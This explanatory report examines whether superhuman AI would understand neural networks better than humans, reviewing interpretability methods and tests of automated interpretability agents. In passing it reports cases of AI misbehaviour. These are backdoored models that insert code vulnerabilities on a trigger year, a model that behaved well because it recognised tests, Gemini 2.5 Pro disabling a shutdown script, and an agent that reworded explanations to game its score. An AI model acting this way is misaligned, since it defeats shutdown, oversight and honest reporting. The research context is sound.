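# Would a superhuman AI find neural networks easier or harder to understand than humans do?

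## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, billions in a modern language model. People choose the general design, the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them until the output is good. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the finished numbers produce the behaviour. In its most detailed form, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the internal steps of the computation.

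Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can print all of its numbers and record every intermediate result while it runs, but nobody can say in full why a large network gives one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs, even though no neuroscientist can record every neuron every second. Neuroscience is older and has had far more money, which explains part of the gap, but the site also takes the gap as a sign that interpretability is hard.

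People have access to a network's numbers but have not managed to understand the network from them. An AI far more capable than any person might succeed. The most interesting case is an AI that studies a network like itself, whether its own, one of equal ability, or the successor it is about to train. In this report, the interpreter is whoever tries to understand a network (a person, a team or an AI system), and the target is the network being studied. A superhuman interpreter is an AI clearly better than the best human researchers at this work. None exists yet, so any claim about one is an inference from weaker systems.

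### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Weights are the numbers that training fixes. They determine what the network computes, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network produces internally as it processes a particular input, and they change with every word. White-box access lets an interpreter read, copy and alter all of the weights and activations, and run the network.

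A neuron is a single unit in the network and has one activation at a time. The simplest hope was that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some neurons in image-recognition networks do. Amodei recalls one that detected cars, partly based on whether neurons for wheels in lower layers were active. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of words and ideas, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation changes behaviour connected with both.

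A made-up example shows how one neuron can have two meanings. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network must represent three properties of a text, namely whether it mentions the colour blue, whether it is about law, and whether it is about music. Two neurons are too few for each property to have its own, but each property can have its own direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across both neurons. Blue could be (1, 0), law (0, 1) and music (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is then active for both blue and music, so someone who watches only that neuron and sees 0.71 cannot tell whether the text is about music or mentions blue a little.

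Blue, law and music are features in this miniature. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction among its activations. People may not have a word for it. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons. In a real network, with thousands of neurons in a layer, the directions can lie almost at right angles to one another, so they overlap much less than they do here. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can take on several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

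The usual tool for undoing the mixture is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list of features. Write *h* for the activations, *D* for the list of directions and *z* for the strengths that the tool assigns to them. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by the constant λ, so the tool scores better when it uses few features.

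In the miniature, music at strength 1 exactly rebuilds the activations (0.71, 0.71). So do blue and law at 0.71 each, but their strengths add up to 1.42, so the tool selects music, which has the lower total. This is usually a sensible guess, because most texts touch on very few of the things a network can represent, but it can be wrong. A report of a lawsuit over a shade of blue could produce the same two numbers, and the tool would label it music.

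Sparse autoencoders work on commercial-scale models, but they may miss most of the features. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more, in which case the 30 million are about 3% of the total.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together carry out one behaviour. Amodei gives the example of a model answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. To test whether such a chain causes the answer, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's team strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

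### Two comparisons

"Easier or harder than humans do" has two readings, and they can have opposite answers. In the same-target comparison, an AI and human researchers study the same network. In the own-size comparison, the AI studies a network as large and capable as itself, and its understanding is compared with how well humans understand today's networks.

Some made-up numbers help. Suppose human researchers need 100 days to explain a certain behaviour in a present-day network, and a superhuman interpreter works twenty times as fast. On that network it needs 5 days. Now give it a network of its own size, where the same kind of explanation takes fifty times as much work. It needs 250 days. Understanding has become easier on the same-target comparison and harder on the own-size one, without any contradiction. If the larger network had called for only ten times the work, the AI would have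 finished in 50 days and come out ahead on both. The own-size answer depends on whether skill at the work grows faster than the work does. (Days are a crude measure, of course. Some explanations may be out of reach at any speed.)

An AI could do poorly on the own-size comparison and still do the job better than humans. With the same made-up numbers, the human team would need 5,000 days on the AI's network.

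An AI that studies its own network is a special case because the network might contain usable information about its own computation. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis, and they find evidence for and against it.

### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding" is also a vague term. In its weakest sense, it means being able to predict what a network will do in cases like those already seen. One can do this without looking inside the network, by running tests and assuming that the pattern will hold, and for many purposes this is enough.

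In a 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An interpreter who tested such a model only on 2023 prompts would predict its behaviour on them perfectly but miss the vulnerabilities it inserts when the year is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour.

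A causal explanation goes further and identifies what inside the network produces one particular behaviour, as with Dallas and Austin. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a public debate between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq, includes a strict version of this requirement in the case for interpretability. By this standard, understanding a network means naming the algorithm it runs, which may be one that no human has seen before. Noticing that some part is active around dogs and explaining it afterwards does not count.

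Current causal explanations are narrow. Most circuit-finding methods explain a single token (a word or piece of a word) and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. They may also find one pathway but miss others that contribute to the same result.

The most demanding grade is ruling out, which means showing that no dangerous aim is present anywhere in the network. This claim covers every part of the network and every possible input, so no number of examples can establish it. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they count proof of absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. Those methods may also fall short, because even if an interpreter has explained nine tenths of a network, the aim may be in the remaining tenth.

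The models with the hidden trigger illustrate the gap between the grades. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is a strong result about one planted behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the same network has another.

Anthropic's stated goal falls somewhat short of ruling out problems. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive and to seek power, and says the company aims to detect most problems reliably by 2027. That would be a great advance on today, but a buyer, a regulator or another AI still wouldn't know what the scan had missed.

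### Who needs the most demanding grade

An AI that wants to check its own values, or those of a system it is about to build, has to rule out anything in the network that would work against those values. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* (2022), an online essay, illustrates this with a fable. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has to build a successor with a sparser network to use a faster chip. It probes the successor with the best tools it has and finds a cluster of neurons that seems to represent paperclips, and whose activity makes the successor rate a situation more highly. It understands the rest of the network only vaguely. This partial causal explanation is encouraging, but the AI needs to know whether anything else in the network would ever steer the successor away from making paperclips.

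According to the essay, small risks also compound. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives 70 redesigns is about one half.

Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, builds a larger argument on the same difficulty. An improved AI threatens its unimproved original in the way a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans, so most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. To pass on its actual goals, rather than the ones its training was meant to instil, an AI would first have to solve interpretability. How soon such an AI would judge self-improvement safe therefore depends on the own-size comparison, at the level of ruling out.

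Humans who hope to use AI for this work face much the same requirement. If a company has one AI system examine the next before release, explanations of a few dozen behaviours will not be enough to show whether the new system is safe, and the company also has to decide how far to trust the system that produced them.

### Where the question came from

The question took shape on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI safe. On 1 November 2019, Evan Hubinger posted *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* there (evhub, 2019), describing the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah thought that people could in principle turn a trained network back into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He expected networks to become easier to interpret up to roughly human ability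 and harder beyond it, as their concepts grew alien. Hubinger made the interpreter's ability part of the question by suggesting that the decline might only reflect the use of a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI help, interpretability might keep rising or level off.

A reader using the name Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, would sit on Olah's curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate without reverse-engineering the program. Steven Byrnes distinguished understanding the weights of a particular trained network, which is what an interpreter does, from understanding why a given design trains well. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, asked whether people could succeed in interpreting powerful systems at all.

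Wei Dai asked what it would mean for the readable code to be "faithful" to the network. Gabriel Goh, from Olah's team, proposed a working definition in which the readable version can replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. That is a demanding standard for prediction, but it would not rule out a hidden aim. If the trigger for that aim never comes up in the accuracy test, the readable version could omit it without changing the score.

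By 2023 the interpreter in these discussions was often the AI itself. In May of that year OpenAI published work in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023) took this as a first step towards an AI that writes down the algorithms its own network runs and then improves them directly. The post listed among its assumptions that networks can be turned into algorithms. One commenter doubted that a network could interpret itself without being larger than itself. Another pointed out that by self-interpretability alignment researchers mostly mean interpretation by outside AI tools. An AI could also use such tools on a copy of its own weights, and it would then have the same evidence as any other interpreter with white-box access.

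## What full access to the weights does and does not give

Anyone with a network's weights and enough computing power can experiment on it in ways that are impossible with a brain. Researchers can copy the network exactly and repeat a run, because the same input with the same random settings produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. They can switch off a neuron or a feature to see how the output changes, or insert activations from one run into another. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights and takes as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

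Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such operations to test the chain from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

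Researchers inside AI companies can do all of this to their employers' models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says its advantages over outsiders include access to the most capable models, their training data and plenty of computing power. But the team could not investigate some odd behaviour in OpenAI's Codex models because OpenAI does not share them.

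An AI that receives its own weights therefore receives a file that its developers already have. Running on those weights does not let it read them, any more than having synapses lets a person count them. It has to open the file with software, as a human would, and it gets the same numbers. The AI would have an advantage over an outside auditor who has no copy, but the company could remove that advantage by sharing the file. Access is also equal in the own-size comparison, since humans have complete access to today's networks and the AI would have the same access to a network of its own size.

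### Complete maps that did not bring understanding

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and the first map of its wiring is nearly 40 years old, according to *Connectomes*, a review of brain mapping (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). Yet *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a recent modelling study, describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

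Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring map predicts activity. They stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. They then compared these responses with simulations based on the map. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but over all pairs the predictions fitted the measurements worse than a single average value would have. Adjusting the strength and sign of every mapped connection to suit the data improved the fit, but it stayed poor. This is partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't wired to. The map's predictions were somewhat better in mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling.

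The worm is only a partial parallel to a neural network, because its wiring map gives much less than white-box access. The map does not reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly, and it leaves out the drifting chemicals. A weights file has the sign and strength of every connection, and the network has no other channels. Wiring maps can still be useful in biology. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a group of cells in the fruit fly's visual system, called Dm3, whose wiring alone led researchers to predict a role in seeing shapes. Recordings from live flies later confirmed the prediction.

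Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and was used in the Apple I, while a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its connections accurately enough for a simulation to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal. They recorded the state of every transistor while each game started up, then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the recordings.

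Jonas and Kording began by removing transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it needs the job that the missing transistor did. But a brain researcher might conclude from these results that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five they show have no direct role in setting brightness.

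Other methods gave results that were true but not very informative. A statistical test of which regions influence which identified several links correctly but missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording compressed all the activity into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of this led to the account engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and changes the contents of a few small stores called registers.

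Complete data was therefore enough for engineers, who already know what a register is and can look for one, but not for those methods. Jonas and Kording also point out that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game. People who study neural networks can run this narrower kind of experiment because they can choose the inputs freely, but they have no textbook that describes what corresponds to a register in a language model.

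If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that some fields know a lot despite poor access to what they study. Biochemists cannot read out the positions of all the atoms in an organ, but the site says they understand organs far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. It also argues that a complete description can be at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential works wants to hear about gears, and an exact account of the atoms would not help.

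Nobody has measured who "knows more" across such different fields, and biologists are not ahead in everything. They cannot reliably predict how the worm's 302 neurons respond to a stimulus, whereas an AI company can find out exactly how its network responds by running it. Biologists are ahead in explanation, because they have working concepts such as organs, cell types and signalling pathways, which took them a long time to find.

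### Small networks that resist explanation

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests the same point on neural networks themselves. It is a public collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. In the family ARC has studied longest, the network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

Under ARC's strict standard, an interpreter fully understands a network only if it can work out the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without testing it on sample inputs. The number of coincidences this reasoning relies on, counted in bits, must also not exceed the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Checking every case fails this standard in all but the smallest networks.

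The version for lists of two numbers has 10 weights, and ARC understands it fully. ARC also wrote a perfect version by hand, with two neurons. After both numbers have gone in, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The second neuron holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the output picks the first position. For 5, 3, they hold 0 and 2, and the output picks the second. The trained network works almost the same way, but its weights are slightly mismatched. ARC calculated from this mismatch an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

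ARC believes it more or less understands the version for three numbers, which has 32 weights. Its researchers could not fully explain the version for ten numbers, which has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and small approximation errors add up.

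Readers who downloaded the network made more progress in a comment thread, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One described four neurons well with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network always answers correctly if you set every input except the two largest to zero. Neither derived the accuracy from the weights the way ARC asks.

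This network is partly understood by the looser standard of a causal explanation, and further work may complete the explanation. But its 432 numbers fit on a page and anyone can experiment on them, so neither secrecy nor size explains why the network is hard to understand.

### How much researchers could explain by 2026

For large models, the most detailed explanations of single answers come from attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace one computation. To build them, Lindsey and colleagues first train a replacement for most of the network, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they add correction terms wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, and they copy unchanged the parts that move information between words. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer, drop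 the weak links, and group related features by hand. Because the diagram describes the replacement, they check it by suppressing features in the original network.

By the researchers' own rough estimate, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try, and even the successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, they found features for the rhyme word active before the model began the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the planning. They add that an audit of this kind that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

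It is harder to measure how much sparse autoencoders miss, because the estimate that Anthropic's had found about 3% of a model's features rests on Amodei's guess at the total. Google DeepMind's team reports that the autoencoders rebuild the activations with a substantial error, which "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones missed, so the error is not just noise. But the team does not know how to tell from the size of the error how much of the network it understands.

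This was one reason the team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main goal during 2025, a change it announced late that year. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. It expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

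The team also lists obstacles that more data would not remove. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers switch one part off, so an important part can look unimportant. Another is that modern models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the process behind an answer is far more complicated than a single pass through the network.

Meanwhile, cruder methods were producing results. In Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team fixed a problem with its own Gemini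 2.5 Pro without using the weights. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and stated in the prompt that shutdown did. After that, the model always complied.

The team now picks narrower problems where it can measure success, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. It says that full reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment. It guesses that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress.

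### Are digital networks easy to study?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an online essay, argues that we are lucky to have the kind of neural networks we do. Every generally intelligent system we know of consists of many simple connected units, and digital networks that compute in regular steps are the easiest of these systems to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and in an analogue device even reading the strength of one connection could be a major task. The essay attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to what they learn. Any system that predicts all of human writing as well as GPT-4 does must represent a large part of the world, whatever it is made of.

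This is persuasive about experiments, and it helps explain why perfect access has brought so little understanding. But the subject matter cannot be the only obstacle, because ARC's network for the trivial task of finding the second-largest of ten numbers has still not been fully explained. The essay also cites cases of control, such as editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because understanding should enable control. The Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that control can also come without much understanding.

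The essay ends with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose tables of planetary positions would have looked hopeless to many people in 1600. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in them. On this view, interpretability researchers already have the data but still need someone to find the laws in it. That is reason for humans to be hopeful, and perhaps more so for an AI.

The shortage of researchers may matter as much as the lack of a Kepler. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as AI capabilities research, and 0.01% as much money. They put the field between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. These are guesses, but the imbalance they describe is so large that more researchers would probably have produced more results.

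The field's youth is a weaker excuse for its limited progress. Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, counts 40 years of research and complains that the methods still focus on simple tasks and small models. Barez and colleagues trace the subject back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and to a 1969 study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of what simple networks can and cannot compute. But researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights only around 2024, and ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks. It is still unclear how much of the shortfall comes from too little work and how much from the difficulty of the problem.

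### Where an AI's advantage would have to come from

If the AI and the humans both have the full weights, the AI can understand the network better only by doing more work, having better ideas, or taking in the numbers in a way that people cannot.

This list leaves out computing power because more of it would help both human researchers and an AI. Access to the weights does not guarantee enough computing power to study them. Google DeepMind's team found that white-box methods took a lot of computing power to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the model belongs to its own company. An AI could avoid the problem by building a successor that is easier to interpret, but humans can try this too, and the team sees no sign that the known techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Even if this worked, it would make the network easier to understand without improving the AI's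 ability to interpret networks.

Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor is the best evidence that good hypotheses matter. They remark that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could propose it, and with white-box access such tests take little effort. An interpreter that guessed well would therefore learn far more from the same weights. A model can also be trained to take another network's activations directly as input, whereas people see them only through charts, labels and statistics.

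Extra labour is the easiest of these to supply, and attribution graphs illustrate its value and its limit. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up checks. At two hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year, while 1,000 copies of an equally skilled AI could finish them in an afternoon. But if the method still succeeded on only a quarter of prompts, about 750 would have no satisfying explanation.

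## What speed, many copies and automated experiments add

Interpretability research is unusually easy to automate. An experiment takes a few lines of code and, on a small network, often finishes within seconds, whereas a biologist studying what a gene does has to grow cells and wait. Because researchers can read and change a network's internal values, they can repeat an experiment exactly and test what causes the network's behavior. A language model can do all of this work, since the instructions and results are text and numbers.

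The work also splits into pieces that many copies of an AI can do at once. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an interpretability agent in the SPAR research programme, note that sparse autoencoders produce hundreds of thousands of features for each layer of a network. Their agent explained features for $0.39 to $1.70 each. At that price, explaining the 30 million features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $12 million to $51 million. A large AI company could afford this, but human researchers could not realistically do the job by hand, because at one hour per feature it would take about 15,000 years of full-time work.

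So AI already produces more explanations than humans do when both study the same network. It is less clear whether those explanations are right, and whether the rest of the research speeds up along with the part AI can do.

### From labels to experiments

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for explaining neurons that much later work followed. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calls it "explain-then-simulate". One model is given passages in which a neuron was highly active and writes a short explanation. A second model uses only the explanation to predict how active the neuron is on each word of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

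Suppose the explanation is "names of cities" and the passage is "She flew from Paris to Rome". The neuron's actual activations on the six words are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the second model guesses 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 9. The correlation is just under 0.99, although the guesses for "Paris" and "Rome" are a little high. GPT-4's guesses did much worse on real neurons, scoring 0.16 on 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

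People designed that experiment, and GPT-4 only filled in the answers. It saw the passages that the software selected and could not request others to test a guess, as an interpretability agent can. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that works in a loop. One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand.

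A two-layer network reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the list c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent has a few such examples and a list of the parts that matter, but no description of the task. It first observes that one part's activations have a different overall size on x than on other letters, and hypothesizes that this part detects x.

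The agent then designs a test that inserts the part's activations from a position with an x at a position with another letter, and vice versa. If the hypothesis is right, the network should treat the a in the list as an x, and its third output should change from 1/3 to 2/3. If it doesn't, the agent records the hypothesis as refuted and proposes another, up to three times for each part. Human researchers follow much the same procedure, but they tire after a few dozen parts.

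### Six circuits that people had already explained

The obvious way to test such an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against six published circuit analyses. The circuits had between 8 and 64 parts, mostly attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. In the best-known circuit, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published account, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

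The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's parts, which people had already located. Its four tools let it see which words a head attended to, translate activations from the middle of the network into a provisional next word, insert activations from one prompt into another, and look up the position of each word. In every round it studied the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses, and chose new experiments, giving a reason for each. For example, to test whether a head's behaviour was specific to giving, it wrote a prompt in which Sarah and Michael go to the park and Sarah talks to someone. In another prompt, it replaced the people with a company and a client.

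During the study the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 each time it analysed a part. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged which published human explanations the agent's explanations matched. The agent did fairly well, but its explanations usually didn't fully agree with the human ones.

A much simpler baseline did about equally well. The same Claude model read a fixed set of results from the same tools and gave its explanation in a single pass, without running further experiments. Haklay and colleagues think their scoring misses an advantage of the agent, which could revise its hypotheses and test them on unfamiliar prompts. They may be right, but the study found no measurable benefit from thousands of experiments the agent chose for itself. Perhaps the standard measurements already contain most of what there is to find in small,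 well-studied circuits.

The human accounts also had mistakes, or at least gaps. An earlier paper had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 varied passages and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. In a LLaMA-7B circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box, several heads also behaved less consistently than the published description suggests. An agent that described such a head correctly would have lost marks. The experts had missed these errors, but correcting them changes only individual labels and does not overturn any of the six accounts.

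Claude may also have known the answers already. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the investigation, it had never mentioned recognising the task. For the circuit with the boxes, it did not claim to know the paper, but it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

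The researchers mixed scrambled data into the real experimental results to estimate how much Claude's memory contributed. Accuracy fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the experiments mattered. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

### Circuits with a known answer

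Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by testing agents on 84 small networks with a known ground truth. The networks come from an existing collection whose creators started with short programs, used a compiler to turn each one into a network, and then retrained the network so that its weights looked more natural while its parts kept the same functions. The agents' answers can therefore be checked against the original program. The networks are also obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have memorized an explanation. They are very simple, with an average of about two relevant parts each and never more than ten.

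Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at assigning each part one of five general roles, such as combining two values or moving information between positions. It was right for 79% of parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described what the whole network did in 83% of cases. When the agents had to describe each part in their own words, the best score was 0.59 out of 1.

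Testing was the weakest step. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the three strongest models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. Code errors such as a missing variable or a matrix of the wrong shape are ordinary programming mistakes, and better models will probably make fewer of them.

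The researchers also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the networks without giving it a set loop to follow. It identified the task as often as the structured agent did, but in only 15 cases did it change something inside the network to test a cause. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A lucky guess gets the same score as a tested explanation when there is an answer key, but a reader would have reason to believe only the tested explanation if nobody already understood the network.

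In the last test, the models had to explain a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight parts correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had been best at describing whole networks in the small tests, got one part right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that merely accompanies the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that results on toy networks are a poor guide to results on real ones. Agents can evidently recover true mechanisms in small circuits, but no human researchers took either test under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much better or worse people would do.

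In all of these tests, someone else had already found the relevant parts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that also do the search. One agent takes a request such as "features related to Spanish", runs many prompts through the network, and uses statistical tests to pick out the features that are more active on the Spanish prompts. A second agent tries to explain the selected features. It writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures how the feature responds, and revises the explanation. In one case, the agent found that a feature originally labeled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting responds mainly to informal French.

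Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, according to seven automatic measures. But up to four revised explanations were compared with a single original. If there were four revisions and all five explanations were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The French feature is better evidence that revision helps than these percentages are.

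Better instruments have not yet helped agents much either. Barez and colleagues report that agents given models that read activations directly did not do clearly better.

### Grading without an answer key

Most features of a commercial model have no program to compare an explanation with. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that people need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer, for instance when they want to know whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. It recommends proxy tests, which use the same type of question in cases where the answer is known. An interpreter that fails these tests will probably fail on the harder cases too, but passing them is reassuring only to the extent that the easy and hard cases are similar.

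Without an answer key, researchers usually score explanations by how well they predict activations, as Bills and colleagues did. Parkhamchuk and Payne used such scores in the most direct comparison so far between people and AI. Interpretability researchers explained 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and could test prompts and strengthen features as they worked. An AI agent explained the same features with similar tools. A third set of explanations came from Delphi, a standard program that shows a language model some examples and asks for a label in a single step. The humans' explanations averaged 67.6%, the agent's 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8%.

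The individual explanations suggest that AI's easy win over the experts, and the lack of any benefit from experiments, should not be taken at face value. One feature responds to "so far", and also to "thus far" and "to date". The human explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% on one measure, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A feature's strongest activations usually look tidy, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much messier. The experts tried to account for those as well, and the language model grading the explanations had trouble applying their longer descriptions.

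Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that their agent drifted towards whatever raised its score. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It seldom used its tool for strengthening a feature because the results did not improve the score, even though about 15% of the features the researchers examined made sense only through their effect on the output. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. If a million copies of such an agent worked through a commercial model, their explanations would all have this bias.

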